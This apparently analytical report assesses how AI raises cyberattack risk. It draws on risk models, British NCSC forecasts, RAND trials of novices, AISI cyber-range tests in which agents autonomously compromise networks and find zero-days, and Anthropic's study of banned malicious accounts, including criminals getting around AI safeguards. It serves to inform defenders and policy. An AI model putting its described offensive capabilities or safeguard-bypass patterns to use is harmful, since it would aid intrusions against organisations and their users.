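No factor dominates across the scenarios, and one that accounts for most of the change in one scenario can account for almost none in another. Attackers' skill also has no clear relationship to how much they gain. The chance of success rises with the AI of October 2025 in every scenario except OC2 data breach and OC5 espionage. Volume uplift is greatest for OC1 phishing and OC2 data breach, at both levels of AI. On these estimates, the AI of October 2025 lets OC2 data thieves carry out more attacks without making each one more likely to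 succeed.

The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest driver. The simulated experts argued that more attempts would attract more police attention and that attackers would run short of infrastructure. This finding conflicts with the economic argument that agents free existing criminals to run many intrusions at once. Both constraints are real, but the finding is weak evidence against the economic argument because neither benchmark measures how many intrusions one person can supervise. The benchmarks test finding and exploiting flaws or solving puzzles, so an estimator can learn little from a higher score about how much of a criminal's working day an agent could take over.

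The ransomware scenarios fit that argument better. In them, AI increases the number of attackers who target small firms, and successful attacks on those firms rise a lot. For large firms, the number of attackers hardly changes and successful attacks rise only modestly. If AI mainly let ransomware groups move up to bigger victims, large firms should see more of the increase.

The results for infrastructure are mixed. The number of attackers who target large facilities grows relative to the number who target small ones, especially between the October 2025 level and the saturated level, which could indicate target uplift. But successful attacks increase less against large facilities than against small ones, so more attackers may be trying to hit large facilities without a matching rise in successes.

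The strangest result is for OC5 espionage, where all four factors fall below the baseline with the AI of October 2025. This would mean that the best-resourced spies in the world do worse with AI than without it. The simulated experts suggested that unreliable tools could mislead skilled operators or slow them down, but acknowledged that such operators could probably limit the problem. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the decrease to their method.

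For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models calculate the average as (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6. Suppose, for example, that the baseline has a best guess of 100 and a range of 50 to 1,000, which gives an average of about 242. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 100 but narrows the range to between 80 and 120, the average falls by more than half, to 100. The same problem contributed to a decrease in expected harm from ransomware against large firms, so that result is also doubtful.

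### How much weight the estimates can bear

The simulated experts' estimates can be compared with those of human experts only for ransomware attacks on small firms. Their estimates of the chances of success differed from the human ones by 6% on average and by at most 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. The human experts also estimated a much larger total increase in harm, sometimes more than ten times as large.

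This matters for comparing volume with sophistication because both components of attack volume are quantities. If the simulated experts were equally cautious in the other eight scenarios, the models understate growth in volume relative to growth in success rates. An estimate that is 70% too low would make a tripling of the number of attackers look like a slight fall. Damage per attack is also a quantity, so the same caution could hide an increase in severity.

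The human estimates are not a firm standard either. They varied far more for quantities than for probabilities, and more for harder benchmark tasks. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. A minority of very high estimates raised the average total above the middle half of the values. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

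The models' "current" AI dates from October 2025 and is also long out of date. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, it produced a working exploit 72.4% of the time. The simulated experts estimated little benefit from the October 2025 AI for large infrastructure because it could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but newer AI can. The saturated estimates are probably a better guide to late 2026, although the simulated experts made them for an AI that did not yet exist.

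Other simplifications push the results in different directions. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, which overstates the risk wherever safeguards work. They also leave out new defences, because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That expectation seems reasonable for firms that take weeks to install fixes, but much less so for a bank or a large software company that uses the same AI to find its own flaws.

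Even perfect estimates of expected yearly loss could not isolate catastrophic risk, because many small losses and one rare disaster can produce the same average. The researchers asked for a best guess and a range for each factor, so estimators had to account for extreme events intuitively, which the researchers acknowledge is hard. They suggest modelling extreme events separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount.

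Ratios to a baseline also fail for attacks that nobody makes yet. The paper gives the example of script kiddies attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If the baseline has no such attackers, calculating the ratio means dividing by zero. The models can estimate how much existing kinds of attack will grow, but not the likelihood that AI will make a new kind possible. The finding from these models that AI increases both the number and the quality of attacks therefore leaves the risk of catastrophe largely undetermined.

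### British forecasts since 2024

The NCSC's assessments draw on classified intelligence as well as public sources, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning as they can with the SaferAI models. But the agency sees incidents that victims never publicise. The NCSC also uses a fixed scale of probability terms, so a move from "realistic possibility" to "highly likely" is a deliberate change in the forecast.

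NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, covered the period to 2025. It rated how much AI would help three classes of attacker at each stage of an attack. In the table below, 0 means no uplift, 1 minimal uplift, 2 moderate uplift, 3 uplift and 4 significant uplift.

| Stage | Most capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Novices and opportunists |
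|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Phishing, other deception and passwords | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Moving through the network | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stealing data | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Novices had the most to gain at the start of an attack, though the agency stressed that they were starting "from low base". They had nothing to gain in moving from one machine to others, so AI would help them break into more accounts and devices but not reach valuable systems from there. The most capable states were best placed to use AI for advanced work because they had the experts, the money and perhaps enough stored malware to train a specialised model. The middle group had no more to gain than the top states at any stage.

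The agency was almost certain that the volume of attacks would rise. It expected the increase to come from improved versions of existing methods, mainly more convincing phishing. This forecast was about AI as an adviser and writer. The agency thought exploit development and movement through networks would still rely on human expertise in the near term.

By May 2025, the focus had moved from emails to software flaws. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, NCSC expected the most significant development to come from using AI to find vulnerabilities and build exploits. It judged that AI would almost certainly make known vulnerabilities easier for attackers in general to exploit, which would increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. For skilled attackers who could adapt or build models, it judged that AI was highly likely to improve the discovery of zero-days.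 It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

Novices would still gain from a low base, mostly by using tools from skilled criminals, who would get around the safeguards on commercial AI and sell the resulting tools as a service. Novices would use them for opportunistic spying and disruption. In this assessment, AI would give the least skilled attackers easier access to ordinary attacks and the most skilled attackers better zero-days.

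The same assessment said that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. Four months later, the spy group that used Claude Code left most of the technical work to the agent. People still directed the operation, so the forecast was not strictly wrong, but their role was much smaller than a reader in May 2025 would probably have imagined. The assessment did warn that technical surprise was likely.

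RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June 2026 the agency, looking ahead to 2028, expected attackers to use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale. That month the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months.

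In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the AI chapter of its November 2026 Annual Review, the NCSC similarly considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change attackers' goals but highly likely that it will increase their speed, scale and efficiency. At the launch, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), he said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit old weaknesses on a far larger scale.

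The forecasts for states and infrastructure had become much firmer. In *NCSC annual review*, Constantin (2026) reports that the agency considered it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. It named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure. It also considered it highly likely that someone would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

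The ransomware forecast could come true even if attacks become no more sophisticated. An ordinary criminal group could use AI to write malware that a person could have written, and use it against a poorly defended water company. The forecast does not cover whether the attack would succeed, how much damage it would do or whether it would have been impossible without AI.

The year's incidents also suggest that attackers could expand their attacks considerably without new methods. According to Constantin, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 of them as nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting a public-facing application, phishing, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote service. Even state-linked groups often relied on flaws that the victims could already have fixed,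 according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

Martin also reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered flaws. This seems to conflict with VulnCheck's figures, which imply that attackers were using about twice as many flaws. Both could be true if attackers have a wider choice of flaws but have not yet breached many more organisations. The unprecedented rise Horne described was still a forecast in early November. The agency expected defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they control their own systems, but only if they invest in using it.

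The forecasts changed considerably on what AI could do, but much less on how it would cause harm. The main expected benefit to attackers shifted from better phishing to faster discovery and exploitation of flaws, but the central expectation was still more attacks by familiar methods. The NCSC's view of AI's capability was still changing at the start of December, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

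### Do mid-level groups gain most?

An article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes CrowdStrike's judgement that moderately resourced attackers who want money or disruption are "highly likely to benefit the most" from AI. The examples are Akira, a ransomware group that has hit more than 250 organisations, and North Korea. This view differs from both the SaferAI results and the NCSC's 2024 table.

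The argument is that attackers need some skill to use AI well, but those with plenty of skill and staff gain little from it. The leading states could already do most of what AI offered them. When the Russian group Fancy Bear built a language model into its malware, CrowdStrike found no meaningful increase in effectiveness or sophistication. Beginners have more to gain but cannot recognise the AI's mistakes. The ransomware families FunkLocker and RALord share encryption flaws from templates produced by WormGPT, an AI tool for criminals. Groups in the middle know enough to correct such errors, and before AI they lacked the staff to work quickly and on a large scale.

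If this is right, AI narrows the gap between mid-level and elite attackers. More groups could then run operations close to elite level, even if elite attackers become no more capable. For a hospital or a manufacturer, that would be worse than many clumsy attacks by beginners, because the additional attackers would be competent.

The SaferAI models give this view little support. With the AI of October 2025, the largest relative increase in harm is at the bottom of the scale, in OC1 phishing, and there is no clear pattern among the higher levels. Given how the simulated experts handled quantities, this is not strong evidence against the view. The NCSC's ratings contradict it less than they seem to, because they cover how much better an attacker becomes at each stage, whereas CrowdStrike judged overall benefit. A group that becomes only slightly better at each stage but can run five times as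 many operations may still gain the most.

The claim about beginners is the weakest part of the argument. It fits a chatbot much better than an agent, which can test its own code and correct many of its mistakes without the operator's help. RAND concluded that the AI of April 2026 puts offensive capability within reach of novices, which suggests that the advantage mid-level groups have here is already shrinking.

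Their other advantages may last longer. An established ransomware group has ways to launder money, people who negotiate with victims and a reputation for restoring files after payment. A novice with an equally good agent has none of these. Mid-level groups could therefore still benefit most from agents in profit-driven crime, even after agents have made the groups' technical skill much less valuable. This limit on novices matters least for purely destructive attacks, which don't require laundering money or negotiating.

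## Controlled tests of novices with agents and of the strongest models

Controlled tests can replace some of the forecasters' guesses with measurements. Testers can give AI to beginners and count how many complete an attack, which shows how far it lowers the skill floor. They can also test the strongest models against the hardest networks they can build to see how close AI has come to the capability ceiling.

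### Novices with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Only half of the 157 participants could use AI, and they used it as a chatbot. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

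The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. RAND recorded who completed each of three attack chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most estimates of uplift were statistically insignificant, meaning chance alone could explain them.

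The 157 people were split by skill and by access to AI, so each group was small. If each of the four groups had about 40 people, and AI raised the share of novices who finished from 30% to 48%, that 18-point gain would have a margin of error of about 21 points. The result would be consistent with AI making no difference to novices, or with it helping them by nearly 40 points. The evidence that novices gain more than skilled people would be even weaker, because the 13-point difference between their gains would have a margin of error of about 30 points.

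Novices gained most on the first questions of an attack chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but did not help equally at every later step. If AI helps only with the early steps, more people would attempt attacks but not many more would succeed. RAND therefore advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

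Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These estimates were also not statistically significant. They may understate the gain in speed, because any weaker participants who finished only with AI's help probably did so slowly. Safeguards may also have reduced the benefit. Half of the people with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests.

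### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code in 2026, and it solved every one in under an hour. Model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers had to step in only when a process hung.

| | Trial with people | Retest with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
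| Use of AI | Chatbot that gives advice | Agent that runs the commands |
| Operators | 157 novices and technical participants, half of them with AI | RAND's researchers |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | All solved |

The contrast is large, but it doesn't show how much agents add to chatbots, because the models improved at the same time. To separate the two causes, RAND would also have had to test the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots. The gain would have come mostly from autonomous execution if the 2025 models had also succeeded as agents, and mostly from better models if people had also succeeded using the 2026 models as chatbots.

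The retest had no novices either. RAND infers that novices could do the same because the prompts required nothing that a novice lacks. That is convincing for the technical work, but a beginner would still have to install the agent, choose a target and notice when something has gone wrong. RAND thinks installation still daunts some people, though less and less, partly because a chatbot can talk them through it.

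One model in the retest saved time and money by using progress that another model had already made on a target. Some of the measured times and costs may therefore be lower than a fresh attempt would need. Outside the laboratory, if an organisation only partially cleans up after an intrusion, what one attacker leaves behind could make the next attack cheaper.

Other tests point in the same direction as RAND's and are similarly hard to interpret. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes how Forescout, a security company, repeated an earlier chatbot test with agents that could run commands and analysis tools. Some public models could now find and exploit flaws without elaborate prompts, but false positives were still common and only a few models handled the harder tasks well.

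A contest on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers, offers some evidence on who gains most from AI. It had 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of the AI teams finished at least one challenge, against 46% of the human teams. AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. This fits the idea that AI helps less skilled people more. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have been more skilled or determined to begin with.

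RAND's challenges were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must find a hidden string of text on a deliberately vulnerable system. Nobody defends the system, and RAND warns that such exercises leave out any help AI gives defenders. The retest is good evidence that a beginner with an agent can break into an unpatched machine that no one is watching, and many such machines exist.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

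AISI tests the strongest models with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. An early range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines on four connected sections of a company network. The goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). This takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar software functions. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

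In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Opus 4.6 is also one of the two models that solved all of RAND's challenges, so those challenges were evidently much easier than the hardest tasks models could do by then.

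By July, the leading American models were averaging 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable had completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. Because all of these models worked as agents, the move from chatbots to agents cannot explain the rise from 16 steps to 28.5. Better models must account for much of it, so they probably also account for a good part of the difference between RAND's two studies.

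The Last Ones was easier to attack than a careful company's network would be, because it had planted weaknesses and no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that its effect on well-defended ones was uncertain. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial part. *Mythos AI Becomes First Model to Clear AISI Cyber Ranges, Surpassing GPT-5.5* reports that it later completed both ranges.

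AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review of the design by the NCSC. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Nobody planted a way in, so a model has to find one that the designers missed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models:

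| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

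*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network in more detail. It has three separately administered domains, for corporate systems, management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run security software. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but without a username or password for it. Its only guidance was its goal, which was to take control of the research domain's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password.

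The Astra models did this by forming hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. This drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of network protocols and operating systems. AISI had never seen such behaviour in its ranges. The models could make progress on a network with no known weakness, where an attacker who can only apply published techniques would be stuck.

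### What Zero Energy leaves open

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about Zero Energy, and are compatible with a true success rate on that network of about 78% or higher. They don't establish what share of other networks GPT-6.2 Astra could break into, because every run used the same network design, with the same mistakes.

One of those mistakes was AISI's own misconfigured router, which let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the models effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The next version of the range will have separate tests for starting outside and inside.

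This matters less than it might seem, because a foothold is often the easiest part of an intrusion. Attackers can trick an employee or buy a stolen password. Zero Energy tested whether agents could move through a network designed to resist such movement, and they did so without a person's help. In 2024, the NCSC had expected AI to give novices no help at this stage.

A more serious limitation is that Zero Energy had no team watching for intruders or responding to them, only automated security software. A model could experiment for 15 hours and keep going after repeated failures. In a company with good monitoring, some of those failures would have raised an alarm, and the defenders might have removed the intruder long before it succeeded. Zorz lists other differences from a typical company. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that help to isolate stored passwords, which may have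 made the goal easier to reach. The machines also lacked the latest updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so it offered fewer ways in but was also simpler to navigate.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

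Some limitations of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI did not try to get the models' best possible performance, and a better scaffold, a larger budget or an expert giving directions could each improve the results. Thesis9 quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk.

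It is unclear whether the capability ceiling has moved, because AISI has not published a comparison with human attackers on Zero Energy. A good team of professionals might well have broken in too. As Thesis9 points out, building a network is a different job from attacking one, so the five months it took to build the range are not a human baseline for the fastest attack's five hours, though some news coverage contrasted the two. The lack of a human comparison also makes it hard to place Zero Energy on RAND's OC scale, which is based on human effort.

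### Tests on real products

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, comes closer to measuring whether models can do something new, because its FrontierCyber test uses current commercial software and hardware. There are no planted flaws. To succeed, a model may have to find a zero-day or exploit a known vulnerability in a realistic configuration. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular sorted the challenges in advance by how hard it expected them to be:

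| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate more than quadrupled on easy challenges and roughly doubled on medium and hard ones. So even at the frontier, the biggest gain was in how often the model beat the easiest targets. The labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, though. Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Only the Elite category clearly stopped both models, as its label would suggest.

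GPT-6 Astra discovered several zero-days along the way. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker who could connect to a vulnerable server run commands on it and read its data. Even the latest version had the flaw. Another was in the part of a common web browser that runs JavaScript. Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, a protective layer that confines such code, so a real attacker would also have needed a way out of it. A third let an app on an up-to-date mobile device alter or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

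Irregular is disclosing the flaws so that the software's makers can fix them. If a criminal had found the database flaw first, that one difficult discovery could have led to attacks on a great many servers.

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict the Zero Energy result, since AISI describes its network as hardened. The results probably differ because an intruder in a network can look for weak connections between many products, each of which may be secure by itself, while a single well-made product offers fewer such opportunities. A company can therefore buy excellent products and still be easy to break into because of how it has connected them.

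In another Irregular test, CyScenarioBench, models have to plan and carry out long attacks and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench.

The models improved much more slowly at avoiding detection. In Irregular's set of shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on attacking simulated networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Zero Energy had no defenders to evade, so AISI's result does not measure this weakness. If the weakness persists, agents will become dangerous first to organisations that do not monitor their networks, and later, if at all, to those that do.

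The NCSC took a similar view in a post responding to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them. In the post, quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet government security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, which helps only if someone is there to respond. It also said any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

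### Why a cheap success is also a volume result

When only people could carry out a difficult attack, each repetition needed the same scarce experts, so defenders could infer little from one demonstration about how often such attacks would happen. An agent's second attack costs about as much in fees as its first. If GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network like Zero Energy for $168, anyone who can use it without safeguards can break into as many such networks as they can find and pay to attack.

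The budgets in RAND's scale give an idea of the numbers. At the median cost, the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation would pay for about six runs. An OC2 budget of $10,000 would pay for about 60, and an OC3 budget of $1 million for nearly 6,000. Real networks will often be harder than Zero Energy, or better watched, so many runs would fail. The average cost of each successful intrusion is:

**cost per success = cost per run / chance of success**

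If only one run in 100 worked, a success would cost $16,800. That is too much for a hobbyist but a good investment for a gang expecting a $100,000 ransom. Testers who want to know how common an attack will become therefore need to report its cost as well as whether it worked. Costs are falling steeply, with the median on Zero Energy down about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Time limits an agent less than it limits a person, because several copies can work at once. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs with a median length of 15.4 hours would not fit into four days if run one after another, so some must have run in parallel. A human team would have had to hire more people to do that.

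The price covers only model fees, not the cost of choosing victims, getting around safeguards, replacing blocked accounts and turning access into money. For criminals, these steps may now cost more than the intrusion itself. A low price also doesn't help if the model has no chance of succeeding, as may be the case for GPT-6 Astra on the Elite challenges. Agents still have to become more capable before they can increase the number of attacks on the hardest targets.

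### How long before everyone has it

Developers can control who uses their strongest closed models, but this no longer limits access to similar capabilities once a comparable open-weight model exists. The time between the two models' releases is a rough measure of how long only a few people have access to the strongest capabilities.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest require over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a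 cyber range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI regards the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

The length of the lag depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 16 July, with its weights due to follow within days. It completed The Last Ones a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so the lag by average performance was about five months. The leading American models were by then at 28.5 steps, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and its American counterpart, placed Kimi K3 significantly below them.

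Average performance matters less to a criminal who can try a hundred companies than to a spy who has to get into one particular network. Irregular also found that the strongest closed models' remaining advantage came less from basic knowledge of hacking than from staying coherent and recovering from setbacks over a long operation. Open-weight models may therefore increase the number of opportunistic attacks some time before they are very useful for difficult, targeted ones.

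Open-weight models can trail the best closed models by less time and still be further behind in capability. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports that in April 2026 the British government cited an AISI finding that the capabilities of the best models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The earlier lag of 6 to 10 months equalled 0.75 to 1.25 doublings at the old pace, while the newer lag of 4 to 7 months equals 1 to 1.75 doublings at the new pace. This calculation is crude because the findings on lag and doubling time may not measure capability in the same way. It suggests that attackers with open-weight models are getting each new capability sooner while falling further behind whoever has the best closed model.

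If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, they will match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, between March and June 2027. With the longer lag of 2025, they would match it between May and September. The NCSC also expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027. AISI cautions that the lag could change. Its July estimate compared open-weight models with closed ones from before the large jumps of April 2026, and AISI did not claim that open-weight models would reproduce those jumps as quickly.

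Open-weight models will probably also be cheaper. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt at one of its ranges, at the developers' advertised prices, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 140 times for the price of one median success on Zero Energy.

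The lag also gives defenders several months to use the closed models, for instance to test their own networks for paths like those in Zero Energy. Slow patching would waste much of that time. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet "within hours (rather than days)".

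## Records of how attackers use AI

Controlled tests measure what AI can do in an attack, often with its safeguards off. Real attackers may use weaker models, use them badly or not use them at all. Evidence of what they do comes from AI companies that can see what their users ask for, security companies that investigate break-ins, and government agencies that hear from victims.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

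*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger number banned in that period because they had enough detail to match the users' activities to techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics in the edition of the catalogue then in use.

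Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Two thirds (560) used Claude to develop malware, and a similar share used it to disguise their files or code. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to others inside a network. Fairly few used it to attack cloud infrastructure or the systems that manage a company's logins, which are common targets in real intrusions.

About 80% of the accounts involved misuse of Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write them. The share used for autonomous attacks may be smaller, because Claude Code is mainly a tool for writing software. Even if all 54 users who moved through networks did so with Claude Code, they would be only about 8% of those who misused it. The rest could have had the agent write malware that they then used themselves.

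Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Formulas for expected harm multiply their factors instead, so any zero factor makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues wanted the score to flag even someone who had built working malware but had no known victims, or a beginner who had accidentally produced a self-spreading exploit. If the three components counted equally, a user with 80% of the maximum on the first two and zero on the third would score 53 by addition and 0 by multiplication. The score therefore measures how much a case should worry defenders and is a poor guide to how much damage it will do.

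The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. This rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. If each half contained 416 accounts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points, far less than the rise of about 23 points.

The rise may still look larger than it was, because a modest general increase pushes many scores over a cut-off when they lie close to it. If the scores followed a bell curve of constant width, a rise of only about 0.6 standard deviations in the average would produce this change. The percentages also don't measure whether the number of attackers grew, since they are shares of a selected group. Guru and colleagues write that this number is growing too, but that claim needs separate evidence.

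Users shifted towards work inside networks. Between the two halves, searches for accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes are small next to the rise in scores. The median user employed 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques hardly changed. Much of the rise in scores therefore probably came from something other than the choice of techniques, such as more serious targets, a model that did more of the work, or better information about each case.

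Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The scores draw partly on safety classifiers, automated systems that flag dangerous requests. If the classifiers became better at recognising work inside networks, scores would rise even if attackers behaved as before. Anthropic could check this by rescoring accounts from the first half of the period with the classifiers it used at the end, although this would still leave out accounts it had missed.

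### Does the attacker's skill matter less?

A user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). The number of techniques a user employed was an equally weak predictor of risk. The spy group that used Claude Code in September 2025 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users used more.

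Anthropic concludes that an attacker's own skill matters less because the model now supplies much of it. Requests for help with live operations used to come mainly from a small high-risk group, but more users with low or middling skill were making them. According to Anthropic, the most dangerous users stand out by how they connect the model to tools and let it chain the stages of an attack. This fits RAND's finding that an agent can complete attacks with instructions that require no hacking knowledge.

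The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion because the score includes the model's contribution, and experts need less help than beginners. Suppose experts score 30 points higher than beginners on impact but 30 points lower on the model's contribution. The two differences cancel out, so skill appears not to matter even though experts do far more damage. The correlation between skill and impact alone would be more informative.

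The way accounts got into the study could also have weakened the correlation. Imagine 1,000 attackers, of whom 350 are both skilled and harmful, 350 are neither, 150 are only skilled and 150 are only harmful. The correlation between skill and harm is 0.4. If the company catches everyone who is skilled or harmful but only half of those who are neither, the correlation among the attackers it catches falls to 0.24.

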